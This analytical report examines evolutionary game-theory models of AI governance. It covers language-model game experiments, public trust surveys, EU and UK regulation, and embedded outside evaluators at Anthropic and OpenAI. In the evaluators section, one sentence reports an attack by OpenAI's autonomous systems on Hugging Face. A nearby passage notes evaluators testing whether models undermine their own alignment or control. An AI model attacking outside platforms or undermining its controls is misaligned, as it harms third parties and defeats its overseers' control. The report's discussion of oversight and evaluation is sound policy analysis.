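They justify this by saying that both involve chance, but the chance has different sources. In the evolutionary model, it determines how often people copy a worse strategy, while in a language model it depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the replies are. *FAIRGAME* used the providers' recommended temperatures, 1.0 for OpenAI's model and 0.3 for Mistral Large. If the governance experiments kept these settings, Mistral Large's results may look more decisive than GPT-4o's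 simply because its replies varied less.

The one-round experiments also cannot reproduce some of the distributions that the theory predicts. The three players answer without seeing one another's choices, so the frequency of each state is the product of three individual frequencies. If users, developers and regulators each cooperate half of the time, each of the eight states appears 12.5% of the time. An evolving population could instead spend half of its time at TCC and half at NDD, because each group adapts to the others. A mixture of TCC and NDD in one-round results therefore doesn't mean that the players found two ways of coordinating.

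A fair comparison would need a selection step, in which players copy strategies that have earned more. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) added such a step to a different game. They measured what five current language models earned when playing each other, then calculated which model would spread if players copied higher earners under the Fermi rule.

Each group in the game has six players, who start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units (20 per player), a disaster destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and by exactly meeting the target when p is above one half.

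Selection favored different models in populations of different sizes. With six players, Qwen3-235B spread most because it contributed slightly less than the others in its group. This made the group less successful: at p = 0.9, the selected populations met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. With 30 players, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk by contributing almost exactly its fair share. Different models won when selection was weak or when one of the models was removed. Counting how often the models gave each answer, without simulating selection, could not have shown these results.

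### What current models do differently

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are now several generations old. The closest work from 2026 tests newer models in other games, so it cannot show how those models would respond to conditional trust. However, it found that cooperation in such experiments often depends little on the payoffs.

Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more than necessary. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing protected nothing. Someone who tested only at high risk would have concluded that the models understood the danger and cooperated to avoid it.

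In the original experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups met the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met it in every game at both values of p, so it was more cooperative than people and less responsive to risk.

Wording mattered mainly when it changed the stated goal. Replacing words such as "disaster" with neutral ones had little effect on most models. Telling players that only their own cash mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, but Grok's only from 39.8 to 36.7. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much more at high risk than at low risk (20.1 units compared with 7.7). The prompt in the four-agent governance game already tells players to maximise their rewards, so adding a goal might not fix its results.

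Asking the models whether they understand the game is not enough either. Three of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually answered correctly when asked which strategy paid more, and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Strong risk aversion could explain some of this, but not why they contributed when the risk was zero.

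*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of AI development races, tested whether the language model could follow the race before interpreting its choices, and found a different weakness. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. But it correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37.0% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 16.7% of the time. A user or regulator in the three-party game also needs to calculate expected payoffs, because its payoff depends on two other players whose choices it cannot see.

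These failures are a reason to test first whether a model understands the game, and to include choices with an obvious right answer. The three-party game has such a choice at ε = 0.2 under ordinary trust, where users always gain by adopting. If a model playing a user refuses to adopt there, it is not responding to the payoffs, and its behaviour in the harder conditions needs another explanation.

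The strongest evidence on roles comes from outside Han's network. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) gave four language models the roles of industrialist, government, activist and citizen in 53 scenarios about environmental policy. In 12 of these, the payoffs favoured pollution without regulation. When the prompts described each role's motives, the models almost never reached that outcome, even when the prompts also included all the payoffs.

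Removing the role descriptions and showing the payoffs changed the results for only two of the models. Qwen2.5-7B then reached the outcome that the payoffs favoured in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it. The Qwen models had not necessarily begun to solve the game properly. Qwen2.5-32B seems to have switched from one default choice to another, because the same change cut its success from 96.1% to 16.6% in scenarios where the payoffs favoured clean production and regulation.

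Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the role descriptions. Across these wordings, the same scenario led to between two and three different outcomes on average, and sometimes to five, although the payoffs never changed. Their models were small and, by 2026, old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. The same effect could occur in the experiments of Buscemi and colleagues, since their players also have roles that come with strong expectations. For example, a language model playing the regulator may regulate only because people expect regulators to do so.

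### Language models as stand-ins for people and institutions

These experiments would be useful for policy if language models behaved like the people and organisations they represent. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the theory either because training data bias the models or because the models capture aspects of real behaviour that the equations leave out. If the second explanation is right, the evolutionary model describes a best case, and real users would be harder to win over than it predicts.

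The results so far fit the first reading better. GPT-4o and Mistral Large give different results on whether conditional trust helps in one-round games, though their results should at least agree on this if the models captured something real about users. GPT-4o's result also changes when a player receives a personality. *Humans Are More Diverse* found that people's strategies in AI races varied more than those of frontier language models, which tended towards extremes. Repeated runs of one language model are therefore more like repeated answers from one person than answers from many users.

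Using one language model for every role adds to this problem because the user, developer and regulator then share the same tendencies, which can make cooperation look easier or harder than it is. Huynh and colleagues found that groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always met the target, but groups in which Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six met it in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the last round. Cooperation with GPT-4o in all three roles might likewise disappear if a different model played the developer.

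Regulators are even harder to represent than users. A public agency's decision to enforce depends on its budget, legal powers, staff, and pressure from ministers and industry. The prompt includes none of these. The language model gives a one-word choice based on a list of numbers, and its answer may reflect its training text about regulators more than how an agency would act under those incentives.

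Language models could still help to design experiments with people. Running a game on several models first can reveal ambiguous instructions or a payoff table that players misread. To replace human users with models, researchers would need to show that the models' choices match those of people in the same game, and that both change in the same way when the payoffs change. The collective-risk game shows why the second condition is necessary, since some models and some human groups met the target at p = 0.9, but only the people stopped doing so when the risk was low.

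Buscemi and colleagues' third purpose is to predict how AI agents would act if they took part in governance, which doesn't require the models to resemble people. If an agency let an AI system decide which developers to inspect, tests would have to use the system it planned to deploy, with its real instructions and information. They would also have to vary what inspections cost and how many developers violate the rules, to find out whether the system's decisions change when they should.

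## Surveys, experiments and enforcement records on real users and regulators

The three-party game's assumptions need evidence from real people and institutions, because language models are poor stand-ins for them. Conditional trust works only if users notice whether a regulator enforces and regulators lose something when they stop enforcing. The repeated-use models depend on users checking. Researchers have surveyed many people about these matters but have much less often observed what people do.

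### Wanting regulation and responding to it

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). KPMG and the University of Melbourne paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran it. The fieldwork took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

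Seven in ten respondents agreed that regulation of AI "is needed". Four other statements described existing protection as sufficient, including "There is adequate regulation of AI" and "The current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe", and overall 43% agreed with them. People who considered regulation adequate were more likely to use AI, with a correlation of 0.45, so the two measures share about a fifth of their variation.

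That looks like conditional trust, and Gillespie and colleagues take it as a reason to build effective regulation. But 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, so at least a quarter must have considered the rules adequate without knowing of any. Their answers probably reflect a general feeling about AI or government, which could make people more likely both to consider the rules adequate and to use AI.

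People may also rate regulation as adequate without thinking their regulator is strict. India had the highest share of people who considered regulation adequate (73%), yet it was the only country where fewer than half wanted AI regulation, and most Indian respondents said there was already too much of it. Discerning users in the models reward a regulator for enforcing, whereas some of these respondents may approve of theirs because it intervenes little.

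Changes over time are more informative than the correlation. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022. Between the two surveys, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the average rating of regulation stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Use grew most in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, from 34–37% to 58–66%. In each of those countries, at most a third of people considered regulation adequate. Use grew without better regulation, although better regulation might have increased it further.

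With the models' usual illustrative payoffs, regulators keep enforcing if at least one user in eight is discerning. Since 17% of respondents knew of some AI law, just enough users may be able to follow a regulator's conduct, but nearly three quarters of them would have to refuse AI if enforcement stopped. Knowing that a law exists is also much easier than knowing whether anybody enforces it. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China, so the same model could produce different results in different countries.

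British polling shows the same gap between opinion and behaviour. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which employs Parker and favours binding rules. In late 2025, 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and the same share agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe". That statement concerns what companies should be allowed to do, and people can agree with it and still use a chatbot. The poll also found that 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. The British public apparently shares the modellers' suspicion of regulators, but the poll did not measure whether anyone had stopped using an AI product because of it.

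Organisations may behave more like discerning users. Parker reports that many British police forces have held back from newer biometric technology because it lacks a proper legal framework. He also reports that a large majority of general practitioners in one study saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adopting AI. Major insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. This supports the suggestion by Alalawi and colleagues that large organisations could act as discerning users on behalf of many others. However, a police force may want rules mainly for legal cover if something goes wrong. A lenient regulator with clear rules would also provide that cover, and the models would then predict adoption of unsafe AI.

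### Certification, information and the freedom to refuse

Gillespie and colleagues also asked people to complete the sentence "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…". Assurance by an independent third party had the lowest support of the eight safeguards listed, though 74% still favored it. The right to keep one's data out of the system had the highest support, at 86%, and laws or policies governing responsible use had 84%.

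These percentages don't measure how much certification would change adoption. Everyone saw the same list, and hardly anyone has a reason to say that a safeguard would make them less trusting. A randomised experiment could measure the effect by showing some people a certified system and others the same system without a certificate, then comparing how many in each group used it. To test conditional trust, the experiment would also have to vary the certifier's record, because if a label increases adoption equally whether or not the certifier does its job, the certifier has no reason to do it.

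Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of what drives trust has a similar limitation. The institutional factor has by far the largest coefficient (0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits). But it combines the perceived adequacy of the law with confidence in governments, technology companies, universities and hospitals to develop and use AI well, so a respondent who likes technology companies can score highly on it without ever having thought about regulators.

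Some experiments provide better evidence about causes, though they measure approval of government decisions instead of adoption. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) describes one in which people approved more of AI-assisted policies when the government had also consulted citizens. Very detailed information about how the AI worked sometimes confused participants. If the same is true of information from regulators, users could learn more from a short, accurate verdict than from a full account of an inspection.

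Conditional trust also requires that users can refuse to use AI. Maggetti points out that people can rarely opt out of AI used by public bodies, or can do so only at a serious disadvantage. Nearly half of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues feared being left behind if they did not use AI. The models set the payoff from refusing at zero. If a worker who refuses instead loses 1 because colleagues get ahead, using a harmful system with a payoff of −0.8 (b_U = 4 and ε = −0.2) is still better than refusing. Users then adopt it, just as they adopt mildly useful unsafe AI in the standard model. Competitive pressure can therefore protect careless developers from the loss of customers that is supposed to discipline them.

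### How often people check

The same study has the broadest figures on how often workers check AI output. Its sample included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Gillespie and colleagues asked those who use AI at work how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Of these, 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The study's summary reports that two in three rely on AI output without evaluating it, but that figure includes people who did so only once or twice.

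Employees also answered questions about five good habits, such as verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it and considering a tool's limitations. For each habit, between 46% and 56% said they did it most of the time or always, and very few said never. Students gave similar answers, with about half saying they regularly engage critically with AI.

These are self-reports, and people tend to exaggerate their diligence. Gillespie and colleagues warn that the survey may understate careless use even though it was anonymous. In Goeschl and Jarke's laboratory game, the experimenters recorded every check that investors paid for. The survey has no such record, so a worker who skims an answer for ten seconds and one who looks up every source can both say that they verify.

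In the repeated-use models, checking by about 11% of users can be enough to keep developers safe. Three times that share of workers in the survey say they never skip evaluation, but their checks reveal something different. In the model of Bashir and colleagues, a check shows whether the developer is safe. A worker who looks up a citation learns whether that citation is right, and can do this for years without finding out whether the developer tested the system for dangerous behaviour.

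Checking must also have consequences to deter careless developers. In the model, users leave after a bad result. Among employees who use AI at work, 56% said they had made mistakes because of it, but they were still using it when surveyed. Some may have switched products or become more careful, which the survey would not show. If most corrected the error and kept using the same product, developers would have lost little.

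Modest evidence suggests that people check less when checking is harder. Employees under more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. This is the expected direction, since time pressure makes checking harder (a higher m in the repeated-use models). The relationship could also run the other way, if careless use leads to mistakes that cause strain.

Maggetti reviews evidence of two opposite reactions to AI errors. Officials sometimes defer to an AI system despite obvious errors, a tendency called automation bias. In other studies, people abandon algorithmic advice after seeing even minor errors and prefer a fallible human. The first group resembles the users in Bashir and colleagues' model who always adopt, and the second resembles its tit-for-tat players, who leave after one bad round. The real-world proportions of these two kinds of user probably depend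 on the task, which a single survey average does not show.

### What regulators gain by enforcing

Conditional trust can keep regulators doing their job only if regulators lose income when users refuse AI. The main public bodies are not funded this way. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, is part of the European Commission. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot fine their developers, is part of a government department. Both depend on public budgets, which politicians set for many reasons besides how many people use AI.

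Governments care about adoption, which could replace income in the models. But recent decisions suggest that they expect strict rules to reduce adoption. Parker writes that the British government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had proposed no AI bill eighteen months after its election, and that it was setting up test schemes that exempt businesses from some regulation. Ministers seem to believe that users will adopt AI even without strict enforcement and that rules mainly slow companies down. If they believed that most users were discerning, they would tighten enforcement to attract them.

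The European Union has moved in the same direction. An amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Parker had criticised the wider package as a rollback of legal protection when the Commission proposed it. Until the new dates, no regulator can penalise a breach of the postponed duties, so there can be no record of enforcement. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images, but only from 2 December 2026.

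In the three-party model, enforcement collapses because individual regulators can save money by not enforcing the rules. In the EU, the legislature delayed the rules before regulators had that choice. The immediate effect on developers is the same. But a real company that expects inspections in December 2027 may start its safety work well before then. Developers in the models can't plan ahead like this, because they only copy strategies that have already succeeded.

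Even before the postponement, most safety work by the leading developers was voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. A few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some risk management practices into law. A company that broke its own voluntary framework would face embarrassment instead of the penalty u.

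### What outside evaluators may publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators cannot punish anyone, so they are closer to the commentators in the media models than to regulators. Unlike journalists, however, they depend on the developer to let them in.

Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require the six METR employees to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

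Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shows how much redaction can matter. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The assessment states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

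The public still learned something it would not have learned from the company alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described an acceleration, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

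In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A discerning user could act on that disagreement but could not judge who was right. The review also came out more than three months after the date it concerned, whereas users in the conditional-trust model know the regulator's conduct before each encounter.

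OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions, for six weeks of work starting in early December 2026. OpenAI approves the staff, sees the report before publication and can request that non-public information be redacted. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version of the report.

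Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in its earlier principles for assessors, also asked for time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it also means users learn later how the developer has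 behaved.

For the evolutionary models, the most valuable part of these agreements is the evaluator's right to describe the restrictions it worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. When an evaluator reports no problems, users need to know whether it was able to look for them, and they can now find out even when they cannot see the evidence.

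The evaluators' incentives fit the models less well. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. These rules guard against the leniency that Clark and Hadfield feared in a market for private regulators. They also remove the income that, in the models, leads regulators to enforce under conditional trust, since an evaluator with no stake in sales loses no income when users refuse the product. Something else has to motivate it, such as its mission, donors or reputation among researchers.

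Evaluators may still have a reason to be gentle, even if they are unpaid, because a developer might not invite them back after a harsh report. OpenAI, for example, will decide whether Transluce gets the broader access it hopes for in a second assessment in early 2027. There is no evidence that this incentive has influenced any assessment so far, and METR's willingness to publish its disagreements with Anthropic is evidence against such influence. A legal right of access would remove the incentive.

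Both companies made their promises in September 2026. NPR connects Altman's promise to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack had drawn wide attention to the dangers of AI. This looks like the "soft" regulation of the media models, in which publicity changes what firms do without any law, but one developer could equally have copied the other. The episode cannot show which process was at work, because two firms responding to the same scandal would look the same as two firms imitating each other.

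### Why wide use does not reveal the state

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Several outcomes of the models involve nearly universal adoption, so widespread use under limited enforcement does not necessarily confirm the model's most pessimistic prediction for useful AI, in which everyone adopts unsafe systems. The table lists four of these outcomes, with the illustrative payoffs used for each model.

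| Outcome | Users who adopt | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces, and unsafe AI is still useful (TDD) | All | None |
| Enforcement cycle with a detection reward | All | Two thirds on average |
| Repeated use with a weak penalty and some users who check | Nearly all | 93% on average |
| Discerning users and regulators that enforce (TCC) | All | All |

The number of users is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to tell the rows apart. A list of fines is also inconclusive, because it may be short only because nobody inspected. The user count does rule out complete refusal of chatbots. It also rules out the case where every user is discerning and accurately informed and no regulator enforces anything, because nobody would then adopt AI.

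People can also use AI without trusting it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it, so at least a fifth of respondents used it regularly despite being wary. Maggetti distinguishes warranted trust, where the system deserves it, from unwarranted trust, where it does not. The first corresponds to TCC and the second to TDD. A survey of users' attitudes would give the same result in either state, so someone has to examine the developers to tell them apart.

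The comparison between use and enforcement also mixes different products. OpenAI's figure mostly counts people who chat with a general assistant, while the postponed EU duties apply to systems used for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring. An employer or bank adopts those systems, but someone else bears much of the harm, and the models leave out that difference.

### What could be estimated

Some of the models' quantities could be estimated with data that exist or soon will. Others would need new kinds of observation.

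| Quantity | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of discerning users | Awareness of AI law, at 17% in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues | Whether anyone leaves when enforcement stops |
| Cost of a check (m) | Timed tasks and usage logs | Most checks reveal errors, not the developer's safety work |
| Share of safe developers (y) | Evaluators' reports | Few companies, with important evidence redacted |
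| Penalty (u) and share of regulators that enforce (z) | Legal maximum fines and, later, inspection records | No record yet for the EU's postponed duties |
| Cost of enforcing (c_R) | Staff time and computing costs of assessments | Cost of a complete inspection system |
| Income that depends on adoption (b_R) | Audit contracts and agency budgets | How budgets would change if users refused AI |
| Risk factor (ε) | Harm and benefit from comparable safe and unsafe systems | Such pairs are rarely available |

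The estimate of enforcement cost is probably the easiest to improve. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine four questions about whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. That is up to 24 person-months of skilled work on one kind of risk at one company, not counting computing costs. At that rate, a regulator covering three kinds of risk at a dozen companies would need up to about 860 person-months for each round of inspections. That would be a lot of work for a small agency, though not for an industry with more than a billion customers.

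Whether it is cheap or expensive in the models depends on b_R, and there is no comparable figure for that. A government could start by checking whether the budgets of its existing regulators, such as those for medicines or aviation, have ever fallen because the public stopped buying what they supervise. If they have not, public agencies lack the income that sustains enforcement under conditional trust, however many users are discerning.

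The strength of selection (β) and the rate at which regulators try new strategies are even harder to estimate. Doing so would require tracking many regulators over many years and recording what each gained or lost from its choices and whether others copied it. No one has such data, because AI regulators are too few and too new.
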